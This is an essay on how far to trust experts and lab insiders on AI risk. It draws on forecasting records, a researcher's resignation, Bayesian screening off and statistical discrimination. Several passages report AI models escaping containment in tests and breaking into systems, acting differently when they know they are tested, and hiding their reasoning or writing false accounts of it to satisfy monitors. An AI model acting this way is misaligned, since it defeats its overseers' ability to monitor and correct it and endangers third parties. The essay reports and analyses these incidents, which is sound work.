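By 2026 the groups' forecasts about AI had moved closer together. In April and May the institute asked a newer panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, with task length measured by the time a human expert would need. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR, which runs the benchmark, published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

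Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so this conclusion suits him, but he found that where his own forecasts missed, they also underestimated the pace of progress. Some forecasts held up, including those that AI would have had little effect on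 employment and economic output so far.

One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, gave a 40 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2030, while the medians for experts and superforecasters were both about 20 percent. Part of the difference may have come from the prize rules, which require two years to pass after publication before a solution counts. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland explains that the biggest influence on his estimate was a statement at the start of 2025 by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from a solution. Mayland had to decide how seriously to take the head of a lab, and he seems to have done well to give Hassabis some weight in this case.

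All these tests concern the near future. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers still need to learn how quickly this ability declines on less ordinary ones. The same is true of people with good records. A superforecaster who estimates the chance of extinction by 2100 is relying on their skill to carry over to an unfamiliar task.

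### Hinton and the radiologists

In *Fool's Expertise* (September 2026), the software engineer Bryan Cantrill accused Hinton of claiming far more than his expertise covers. Cantrill had heard the journalist Ezra Klein ask Jensen Huang in an interview how he could disagree with AI pioneers like Hinton. Cantrill thought Huang should have answered that experience with one kind of system gives a person no authority on another.

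Cantrill's main example is Hinton's 2016 prediction that, in Cantrill's summary, radiology would cease to exist as a profession by 2021. The profession still exists, and Cantrill blames the error on Hinton's failure to ask what radiologists do all day. They do much more than interpret images, and faster interpretation leaves them more time for their other work.

Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that people should therefore stop training radiologists. His knowledge of neural networks was relevant to how well software would read scans. But the advice about training depended on hospitals and the rest of a radiologist's job, which he hadn't studied, so Cantrill is right to call that advice trespassing.

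The example is weaker as evidence about AI risk. It is one prediction, famous because it failed, and Cantrill doesn't compare it with anything Hinton got right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, lists it among four misses out of five settled forecasts, but a list of the most prominent predictions will tend to make anyone in AI look bad. And if Hinton is outside his expertise when he estimates the chance of extinction, his estimate has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which is a reason to ignore the number but not to believe the opposite.

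Cantrill argues more generally that catastrophes involve long chains of causes that cross many fields, so understanding one link doesn't mean understanding the chain. He recommends a report on extinction risk by the research organization RAND. Its researchers consulted six experts on biotechnology, two on nuclear weapons, two on risk analysis and one on climate change. They left out AI experts because they wanted to avoid predicting how AI's capabilities would develop. Instead, they asked what capabilities AI would need to cause each outcome.

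This is the kind of conditional question Ballantyne recommends to people who want to stay within their fields. But a hearer can't tell from the answer how likely a catastrophe is until somebody estimates whether AI will get those capabilities. For that estimate she needs people who know about AI, including Hinton. RAND's analysis and the labs' forecasts address different questions, though Cantrill thinks the analysis deserves considerably more weight than the forecasts.

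### Confident dismissals

Cantrill doesn't fear for humanity's future "at the (metaphorical!) hands of a computer program". His experience with computer systems is relevant to part of the security question. He sensibly tells readers to consult specialists on pathogens and nuclear weapons, although he links to a single social media post to support the view that fears of a new pathogen are misplaced. By his own standard, he should be as wary of his lack of fear as of Hinton's alarm.

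A skeptic can rule out a route to catastrophe by showing that one step will fail, while someone who predicts a catastrophe needs every step of some route to happen. But there may be several routes. A virologist who proved that AI could never help anyone make a new pathogen would not have ruled out catastrophe from cyberattacks or loss of control. To dismiss the whole risk, a skeptic needs a reason that rules out every route, such as AI never becoming capable enough or its developers always being able to control it.

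LeCun's credentials are as relevant to both claims as Hinton's are. But both claims are predictions about future systems, and experts have a poor record of predicting how fast AI improves. They have mostly underestimated the pace, which should worry a skeptic who relies on dangerous capabilities being far away. Those errors are weaker evidence about whether developers can keep control.

Extreme estimates in either direction need strong evidence. If a hearer starts with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 111 in favor of safety to lower it to 0.1 percent. That is more than the surgeon's license provided for competence. To raise it to 99 percent, she needs a ratio of 891 in favor of catastrophe. Nobody's credentials provide evidence nearly that strong on a question this far outside anyone's tested experience. Hinton called estimates like his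 a "wild guess", which is roughly the kind of qualification Gerken asks for, while LeCun said without qualification that he does not worry "at all".

A skeptic could answer that 10 percent is the wrong starting estimate. Nothing has ever wiped out humanity, so a hearer might start at 0.1 percent and stay there until somebody gives her a good reason to move. She needs no expertise in AI to do that. Someone who thinks that building machines more capable than humans is unlike anything in the historical record will start much higher, and no institution offers a credential for choosing between these starting estimates.

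## What lab affiliation shows

A job at an AI lab may indicate three things about a speaker. The lab hired her, which is some evidence of skill. She has probably seen unreleased models and internal test results. She may also have an interest in what people believe about AI, perhaps because she owns shares in the company, feels loyal to her colleagues, resents a manager or joined out of conviction.

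Skill and access normally make a speaker more credible. An interest makes her less credible if it gives her a reason to make the claim, and more credible if it gives her a reason not to. A lab's chief executive has excellent access and a lot of money at stake, while an engineer the lab has just fired has recent access and perhaps a grudge. A hearer who knows only that "someone from Anthropic" made a claim can't tell whether the speaker's position makes it more or less credible overall.

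### Why access differs from competence

A clerk who saw her boss shred the company's accounts is a better witness to the shredding than the country's best accountant, who wasn't there, even if she doesn't understand the accounts. But once someone tells the accountant what was in them, his opinion on whether they concealed a fraud may be worth more than hers.

A lab employee who reports that a model behaved differently during a test is in the clerk's position. If she then predicts that such models will escape human control, she is interpreting what she saw, which also takes skill.

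When a lab researcher publishes a proof or a piece of code, outsiders can check it, so her employer matters less to them. (Whether it stops mattering altogether is a separate question, which philosophers discuss as "screening off.") They can't check a test result that the lab keeps private, so her affiliation keeps its weight there, as their main reason to think she has seen any evidence.

A lab employee may have access only to her own team's work. After she leaves, her knowledge goes out of date quickly because companies release new models every few months.

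### What Coxon said

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a series of posts on September 8, 2026. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text before its developers adjust its behavior. According to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and more than 100 million people saw the posts overnight.

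His argument was narrower than many of the headlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, not fake. He said researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) adds his view that many people at OpenAI, where he also worked, had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them and felt they had to win the race themselves.

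Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believe. He put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10 percent, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His estimate covers ten years, whereas Coxon had written about the end of this decade. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) blurs this difference by giving Hubinger's timeframe as "this decade". Hubinger also said that the risk from current models is low.

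### The attacks on his background

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction but defends him against personal attacks. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) objects to false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, a thread that cast him as a Democratic operative without real evidence, and a description of him as an entry-level employee. Marcus calls the entry-level label absurd because Coxon had already spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

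News reports agree that Coxon spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but they disagree about how long he spent at each. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, while TechSpot dates his move there to July 2026, which would make it about two months. By either account, he knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic, which he had just left, so his description of Anthropic needed support from someone like Hubinger more than his description of OpenAI did.

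Seniority matters less here than the critics assumed, because a junior researcher can report accurately that her colleagues are frightened. But rank does affect what she gets to hear. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do privately, and the reliability of that claim depends on what opportunities he had to hear them in private.

If he were a political operative, as his attackers charged, that interest would be a reason to doubt his sincerity, but it would hardly affect the part of his story that Hubinger confirmed while still working at Anthropic. The attackers may have had interests too. Two weeks later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort by allies of President Trump to make Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

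### What he was in a position to know

Marcus separates what Coxon can speak to from what lies outside his expertise, and complains that the media rarely do. Coxon spent three years in the labs, so he can presumably report what many people there think. Marcus sees less reason to believe that lab employees understand how the world works beyond their technical field. To predict extinction, they need to know how a conflict between humans and machines would go, and he thinks they know nothing about war. He adds that Coxon had not explained how a superintelligent system with a motive to kill people would manage to kill everyone.

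This division seems right, and Coxon's own statements can be sorted further. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), an Axios interview, quotes him as saying that models "know when they're being tested" and that this is now a daily fact of working with them. He was well placed to observe that. But he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, only that he worried the pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. A reader could easily mistake his line about neither company acting responsibly for an eyewitness report of misconduct, when for Anthropic at least it was mostly a judgment about the race and a prediction.

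Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, criticizes the researcher for offering no emails, screenshots or specific occasions on which leaders ignored a warning. A former employee may have legal reasons for withholding such evidence. Still, when an insider describes a particular test, with a date and a result, journalists can ask the company about it, and other insiders can confirm or deny it. People have to take his word for much more if he reports only a general mood.

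Access also gives him little advantage in discussing public events. One of the incidents that helped spur him to speak out happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Hall asked outside specialists about such break-ins in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits generally regards them as security incidents and thinks better security practices may be the more attainable place to start. He also admits that alignment looks much harder to work on than security.

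Even complete access doesn't settle how to interpret an incident. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems in three tests, and described these as operational failures more than alignment failures. It had the logs all along, but in September, after finding a fourth case, it put more emphasis on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness.

### Ball's argument against insiders

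The science writer Philip Ball goes further than Marcus. According to the subheading of his September column, working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) grants that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but complains that they offered nothing an outsider couldn't have. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, and Ball says he could have made up that story himself. He thinks Hubinger's 10 percent figure has no basis.

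Ball is right that the scenario involved no inside knowledge. But his examples support only the conclusion that insiders are no better than outsiders at predicting extinction, not that they are worse. For insiders to be worse, something about lab work would have to distort their judgment more than their access and skill improve it.

Forecasts of AI progress don't support the subheading's further claim, that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong, in the way the argument needs. In Todd's comparison, AI experts and company leaders forecast more accurately than outsiders. Ball's own example, Demis Hassabis, has a mixed record as a guide. Ball reports that drug developers are aghast at Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, but Mayland, the superforecaster, seems to have done well to heed him on mathematics. Hassabis could see his own company's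 mathematics research, while the disease forecast depends on biology, clinical trials and regulators.

So Ball's advice is poor for claims about what the models can do but reasonable for claims about the end of the world. It doesn't cover the claims Coxon was best placed to make, about what goes on inside the labs.

### Whether labs attract people who are already alarmed

Ball could strengthen his case by asking who takes these jobs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, and the company has long presented itself as more safety-minded than other leading labs, so people who fear AI have more reason than others to apply. Suppose that 20 percent of machine learning researchers are alarmed about AI risk, and that alarmed researchers are four times as likely as the rest to join a lab. Half of the lab's staff will then be alarmed before they have seen any unreleased models. An outsider would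 be wrong to take their alarm as a sign of what the lab had found.

Selection probably explains much of the alarm at Anthropic, especially on a team like Hubinger's, whose members chose to work on the problem. It explains less at OpenAI if Coxon is right that many people there have not absorbed the stakes. Selection also reduces alarm at the labs, since people who are frightened enough turn down jobs there or resign, as Coxon did.

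Coxon said that senior employees were more worried. This may be because they see more. But they are also likely to have joined earlier, when AI was a less obvious career and a larger share of recruits may have come with strong beliefs about it, so their worry may instead reflect beliefs they already held.

A change of mind among a lab's employees is better evidence than their level of concern. If people who joined without much fear become afraid after working with the lab's models, selection in hiring can't be the reason. They may have learned something from the models, or they may have picked up the fear from colleagues. A hearer would want to know what changed their minds in order to tell which.

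### Whether money predicts alarm or reassurance

When a speaker has a conflict of interest, how far a hearer should discount her claim depends on how likely she would have been to make it if it were false. In the table, which uses invented rates, a hearer initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a lab's unreleased model is dangerous, and then an insider either warns the public or doesn't.

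| Insider | Warns if the model is dangerous | Warns if it is safe | Ratio for a warning | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing at stake | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% | 6% |
| Gains from alarm | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 28% | 3% |
| Loses from alarm | 40% | 5% | 8 | 67% | 14% |

A warning from someone who benefits from giving it is weak evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety. A warning is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who loses by giving it than from a neutral insider. But that person's silence is less reassuring than a neutral insider's, because she has a reason to keep quiet.

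Critics of the labs mostly put lab staff in the second row. In July, Crilly (2026, *Security expert*) reported on an expert who dismissed Anthropic's warnings about its own AI as pure hype. Ball suggests that alarm can help sell a technology, since one that could end civilization must be powerful, and Marcus claims that venture capitalists invest billions more whenever somebody predicts extinction. Both labs were also preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned.

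There are also reasons to put them in the third row. Companies usually want people to think well of their products, as the drug companies in Goldman's example presumably did. Alarm also had political consequences. According to Fortune, Senator Bernie Sanders said after Coxon's posts that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, which an investor in a lab is very unlikely to have welcomed.

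How much to discount a warning as advertising depends on what it is about. A company might advertise that "our systems will soon be able to hack anything", but saying "we have no plan for controlling them" is unlikely to attract customers. Hubinger's admission should therefore be discounted less than Coxon's more dramatic statements.

Amodei's position shows how hard it is to infer a belief from a shareholding. He said of Coxon, according to paddo, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and he published a plan to keep building. He may simply believe both things. But a warning can also help a company that presents itself as the responsible one, because it makes it seem important who wins. Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips to the same industry, dismisses such fears. A financial stake in AI evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same view, so listeners can't correct for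 it in the same way for everyone.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. Employees have to stay six months before they own any, and he told Mills that he left two months short of that and had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he stood to lose money if alarm lowers the labs' value, or to gain a little if Marcus is right that alarm raises it. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it has no bearing on whether he is right about extinction.

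### The Axios report on unreleased models

In November 2026, outsiders had to rely even more on insiders' access. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

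Checkable evidence supports the claim that the hidden models are far more capable than the public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and other mathematicians can examine the proof. The tests in which models evaded control are private, so readers have only the sources' word for them and Mills's judgment that the sources were in a position to know.

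Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't assess their skill, find out what shares they hold, or tell how many saw the tests rather than heard about them from colleagues. If ten people describe the same test, it is more likely that the test happened, but their accounts are still evidence of only one test. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so two dozen sources can't show how common the worry is.

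The companies' replies, as Mills reports them, make the report more credible because neither denies it. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Both companies have the test results and a reason to correct a false story before investors read it.

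The sources agree much less about what should happen next. Some believe the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several said they fear that executives will choose profits over safety, which is partly a guess about other people's motives. Employees who may have seen much the same tests disagree about whether researchers can solve the problem, so a reader gains little by deferring to insiders on that question.

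## The argument that good work makes credentials irrelevant

When insiders disagree, a hearer can evaluate their arguments instead of choosing whom to believe. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) claims that someone who fully knows the arguments for a statement learns very little more from the authority of the person making it. Yudkowsky has no degree, so he benefits if readers accept this claim. But if he is right, a reader who can follow the essay doesn't need to consider who wrote it.

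### The geologist and the delinquent

In the essay, Arthur listens to two pairs of speakers. The first pair is Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes. Each makes a surprising statement about rocks without supporting it. Arthur gives Barry's statement a 90 percent chance of being true and Charles's 10 percent.

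David and Ernie make surprising statements about physics, and Arthur doesn't know who they are. David gives a detailed explanation with references, while Ernie's explanation relies on several leaps of faith. Both say this is the best explanation they could give to anyone. Arthur again assigns a 90 percent probability to David's statement and 10 percent to Ernie's.

So far authority and argument seem to work the same way. Then Arthur learns what he was missing. Barry and Charles each present a full technical case, the cases are equally good, and the references check out. David and Ernie turn out to have roughly the same credentials (they may both be physicists, or both clowns). Yudkowsky thinks David still has a great advantage over Ernie, but that Barry now has at best a minor one over Charles.

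He explains the difference with a causal chain that runs from the truth of a statement to the quality of the arguments for it, and from there to what experts believe. His reasoning needs four premises:

1. If a statement is true, good arguments for it tend to exist.
2. Experts come across those arguments and change their beliefs accordingly.
3. An expert's belief has no other connection with whether the statement is true.
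4. Arthur knows the arguments and can tell how good they are.

It follows that Arthur learns nothing more about the statement by finding out what the expert believes. In the notation of probability theory, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The credential matters because it indicates how closely a speaker's beliefs follow the arguments, though it isn't itself part of the chain. A geologist's beliefs about rocks follow the arguments closely, while Charles's hardly follow them at all. Once Arthur can learn nothing more from a speaker's belief, he no longer needs to know how closely it follows the arguments.

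Ernie's assurance that he has done his best also matters. Without it, a bad argument from a physicist might only mean that he had better reasons but failed to explain them. If Arthur believes the assurance, he can discount the claim equally whether Ernie is a physicist or a clown.

### Night, sprinkler and sidewalk

Yudkowsky borrows the mathematics from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrates it with a lawn sprinkler that runs for ten minutes at a time. The sidewalk gets slippery a minute after the sprinkler starts and stays slippery until just after it stops. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should therefore put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 90 percent. The sprinkler is on for 10 percent of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should put it at 9 percent.

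What should a person say who knows both facts? The figures of 90 and 9 percent don't determine the answer, because it depends on how the two facts are related. Here, night makes the sidewalk slippery only by way of the sprinkler:

Night → Sprinkler → Slippery

The answer is therefore 90 percent, the same as for someone who doesn't know the time. The sprinkler screens off the night, meaning that once a person knows the sprinkler is on, the time of day gives no further information about the sidewalk. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson, 2009) takes this idea from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach and gives the example of a detective. Fingerprints at the scene are evidence of guilt because they show that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there during the crime, the fingerprints are no further evidence of guilt.

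Pearl's criterion for finding such relations in a diagram of causes is called d-separation, with "d" for "directional". *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on his research group's blog, explains how to apply it. Two things are independent if every path between them is blocked, and a path can follow arrows in either direction. In a chain like the sprinkler's, knowing the middle item blocks the path. If two arrows on the path meet head to head, the path is blocked until somebody learns the item where they meet or one of its effects.

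Two dice illustrate the head-to-head case because both determine their sum. Knowing that the first die shows 6 doesn't help someone guess the second. But if they also know that the sum is 7, they can work out that the second die shows 1.

Geiger, Verma and Pearl, in *d-Separation*, use this criterion in an algorithm that finds every independence implied by the structure of a diagram. The question in the sprinkler example was about the end of the chain and Arthur's is about the beginning, but a block in the middle works in both directions. The mathematics is not in dispute, and Yudkowsky's conclusion follows from his chain. Whether the chain describes real experts and readers remains open. Yudkowsky himself adds "(In theory!)" after saying that experts respond to the evidence.

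### Screening off and swamping

A reader impressed by a brilliant paper may stop caring about its author's degree even if nothing has screened the degree off. The paper may swamp the degree, meaning it is such strong evidence that the degree makes little difference to the final probability.

In the invented research field, a speaker with a PhD has a 62.5 percent chance of being competent and a speaker without one has a 15.6 percent chance. The odds of competence are therefore 5 to 3 with a PhD and 5 to 27 without one, a ninefold difference. If somebody independently checks a sample of each speaker's work and both pass, the effect depends on the check's likelihood ratio, as the table shows.

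| Likelihood ratio of the check | Chance of competence with a PhD | Chance without | Gap in percentage points | Odds with a PhD divided by odds without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 62.5% | 15.6% | 47 | 9 |
| 3 | 83% | 36% | 48 | 9 |
| 20 | 97% | 79% | 18 | 9 |
| 200 | 99.7% | 97% | 2 | 9 |

A check with a ratio of 3 doesn't shrink the gap at all. Someone who skims a paper, finds it sensible and says the author's background no longer matters has probably done a check about that strong. The two speakers don't look much alike until the ratio is well above 20.

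Even after the strongest check in the table, the credential changes the odds by the same factor as before. The chance that the speaker is incompetent is 0.3 percent with a PhD and 2.6 percent without one, almost nine times as high. That difference is too small to matter when deciding whether to finish reading a blog post, but it might matter to a hospital choosing among thousands of surgeons.

To illustrate screening off, suppose instead that claims with good arguments behind them are true 90 percent of the time and claims with bad arguments 20 percent of the time, whoever makes them. People with PhDs have a good argument for 80 percent of their claims, and people without PhDs have one for 30 percent. Before reading the argument, a hearer should give a claim a 76 percent chance of being true if it comes from someone with a PhD and a 41 percent chance if it doesn't. Both figures become 90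 percent if she then finds that the argument is good, or 20 percent if she finds that it is bad. Either way, the 35-point gap disappears, even though she is still uncertain whether the claim is true.

An argument doesn't have to be strong to make credentials irrelevant. Weatherson gives an example from the 2008 presidential election. If a voter comes from either Alabama or Massachusetts, learning that he comes from Massachusetts is good evidence that he voted for Barack Obama. But pro-choice voters in the two states supported Obama at roughly the same rate, a little under two to one. So if we already know that the voter is pro-choice, his state adds almost no evidence about how he voted, even though odds of two to one aren't overwhelming.

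Pollsters can discover this by counting voters. To test it for credentials, a researcher would have to collect papers with equally good arguments and check whether those by people with PhDs hold up more often. If they do, the credential still carries information, and a strong argument can outweigh it but not make it irrelevant. The question is empirical, so a diagram can't settle it in advance.

### The formula for statistical discrimination

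Economists have studied a similar problem in hiring. An employer can see an applicant's test score but wants to know her ability, and the score is partly luck. If he also knows the average ability of some group she belongs to, he can combine the two. Using a group average to judge an individual whose own quality is only partly observed is called statistical discrimination. The economist Edmund Phelps published a model of it in 1972, and *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) still begins its account of the subject with his work and Kenneth Arrow's. As Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, present the model, the employer's best estimate is:

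estimate = r × observed quality + (1 − r) × group average

Here r is the reliability of the observation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability rather than measurement error. The employer can ignore the group if r is 1, but can use only the group average if r is 0, because the score is then just noise.

Suppose researchers with PhDs in some field average 60 on a scale of ability and researchers without them average 50. A reader judges one paper by an author from each group and gives both papers 70. If her judgment has a reliability of 0.5, she should estimate the ability of the author with a PhD at 65 and that of the author without one at 60. With a reliability of 0.9, the estimates are 69 and 68. All four estimates are below 70 because a mark well above average probably includes some error in the author's favor. The gap between the two authors is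 (1 − r) × 10, where r is the reliability, so it shrinks as the reader's judgment improves but vanishes only if she makes no errors.

She can also improve the reliability by reading more papers by each author. At a reliability of 0.5, her errors vary as much as the authors' real abilities do. If her errors on different papers are unrelated, the average over n papers has a reliability of n/(n + 1), so reading nine papers raises it to 0.9. Reading more doesn't correct an error she makes every time, perhaps because she overrates elegant prose.

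The formula also assumes that she knows the group averages. Aigner and Cain think employers will mostly get these right, because an employer who overpays one group will lose out to competitors who don't. A reader of technical claims faces much less pressure to get them right. Say she believes that people without PhDs average 30, when they actually average 50. At a reliability of 0.5, her estimate for the second author falls from 60 to 50, but at 0.9 it falls only from 68 to 66. Careful reading therefore protects an author from a reader's beliefs about his group, whether true or false.

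Reliability may also differ between groups. Phelps mostly assumed that test scores were a better guide to the ability of black applicants than of white ones. Aigner and Cain find this implausible, since the Scholastic Aptitude Test had proved a less reliable indicator of college grades for black students. Similarly, a reader used to academic papers might judge work in other styles less reliably. Suppose both groups average 50, and her reliability is 0.9 for academics and 0.5 for outsiders. If she marks a paper at 70, her best estimate of its quality is 68 if an academic wrote it and 60 if an outsider did. If she marks it at 30, the estimates are 32 and 40. This hurts good outsiders and helps bad ones, although she has no false beliefs about either group.

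### Arguments the reader can't judge

Yudkowsky assumes that Arthur knows enough to understand the technical arguments. Otherwise, he says, they are "just impressive noises", and Arthur's belief in them will depend a great deal on the speaker's authority. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) describes being in that position. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which were so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been taken in. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him too, and so on for several more rounds.

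Alexander stopped being convinced by Velikovsky after he read other crackpots, whose theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the end of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and would accept what the archaeology professors believed unless he wanted to spend thirty years learning the subject.

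He calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness. A person who knows that he can't evaluate some kind of argument doesn't let such arguments persuade him. He defends this as correct by the rules of probability, because if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, convincingness has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a hearer should keep his starting estimate. Reading several crackpots is a good way to learn how convincing false arguments can be, since if ten incompatible theories all seem proven, the feeling of proof has been wrong at least nine times.

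But Alexander concludes more than this reasoning supports. He says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that someone with a good argument about the Early Bronze Age was right, but a ratio of 1 leaves a 2 percent chance at 2 percent, not zero. The ratio also applies only to how convincing the argument sounds, and a reader can often check other things, such as whether the references exist.

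Alexander applies the attitude to himself only for infamously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, but he applies it much more broadly to other people. In a slightly edited repost on Slate Star Codex, he still holds that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99 percent of people, 99 percent of the time. However, he is glad that some people never learn to be helpless, because only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is false.

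One commenter on the original essay replied that judging ideas isn't so hard. She said she was no biologist, but she could tell a study of 15 people from one of 15,000 and had caught arithmetic errors in popular fitness books. Another commenter answered that he knew people with science PhDs who sounded just as self-aware and confident as she did and thought global warming was a hoax. Alexander granted that questions people can easily test against reality are the least vulnerable to crackpots, but he thought the evidence usually leaves people some freedom to choose which of several conflicting studies to believe.

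The difficulty for Yudkowsky's argument is that a reader can observe only how good an argument seems to her, not how good it is. In the screening example, suppose that good arguments seem good to her 90 percent of the time, and bad ones 60 percent of the time. If an argument seems good, she should then give the claim an 80 percent chance of being true if the speaker has a PhD and 47 percent if he doesn't. The gap was 35 points before she read the argument and is 33 points afterward. A sharper reader, to whom only 3 percent of bad arguments seem good, would get 89 and 85 percent. So for any reader who makes mistakes, the argument can swamp the credential but not screen it off, and how much the credential still matters depends on how often she makes them.

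A speaker's skill at persuasion makes it harder to judge a claim by the argument for it, since an argument may seem good because the claim is true or because the speaker is clever. Suppose that true claims always sound convincing, and that false ones do so 10 percent of the time from an ordinary speaker but 80 percent of the time from a champion debater. A hearer who thought a claim 50 percent likely to be true should raise that to 91 percent after a convincing argument from the ordinary speaker, but only to 56 percent after one from the debater. So it still matters a great deal who made the argument, even after she has heard it. An expert talking to laymen has some of the debater's ability to make false claims convincing, which offsets part of the benefit of her credential.

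Even professionals who can follow an argument don't seem to treat their own reading of it as infallible. In three experiments reported in *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) gave arguments to undergraduates and research mathematicians. In some situations, both groups found an argument more persuasive when it carried an expert mathematician's name than when it was anonymous. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos explain the results with a model in which the name has an effect only when the reader is already unsure about the argument. A sensible but fallible reader would behave this way, though the effect alone doesn't show that the mathematicians gave the name the right weight. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that some mathematicians sometimes become highly confident of a result on authority, and sometimes aren't fully convinced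 by a proof they have read.

### Counter-evidence the speaker leaves out

A reader can understand every step of an argument and still not know about evidence it leaves out. Suppose a self-taught writer recommends a dietary supplement and accurately describes three real trials that support it, but has never heard of seven later trials that found no effect. A reader who checks everything he wrote will find no errors, but she would learn something important if she heard that a specialist didn't believe his conclusion.

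In the diagram, this is a second path from the truth to the expert's belief, running through evidence that the speaker never mentioned. Knowing the stated argument blocks only the path through that argument. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that "in practice you can never completely eliminate reliance on authority", because a good authority is more likely to know about any counter-evidence that exists. Ernie's assurance doesn't help, since he can only promise to have included everything he knows.

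One reader of Yudkowsky's essay doubted even that much, commenting that people's stated arguments are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Chris Hallquist made a related point in reply to Alexander, that believing one person's argument without looking further means trusting that person not to leave out relevant evidence. He recommended remembering this and investigating, and said he had found that in disputes such as the one over creationism, it eventually becomes clear who is right. Alexander answered that creationism is a special case because experts have rebutted it point by point, which historians rarely do for pseudohistory.

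Someone's credentials help a reader learn what evidence an argument leaves out only if that person has looked at the evidence. In Field's survey, for instance, most machine learning researchers knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. A reader who wants to know what an argument for AI risk omits will learn more from a critic who has studied the argument than from a more eminent one who hasn't.

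### Steps that take experience to judge

Yudkowsky also concedes that it is very hard to reduce an argument to pure mathematics, and that judging how strong a step is may rely on intuitions a reader can't duplicate "without the same thirty years of experience". He says that if he and E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote extensively on Bayesian probability, made the same statement about that subject, a hearer should find it slightly more probable coming from Jaynes. He thinks Jaynes's fifty extra years of experience should count for something, though a stronger argument can easily outweigh them.

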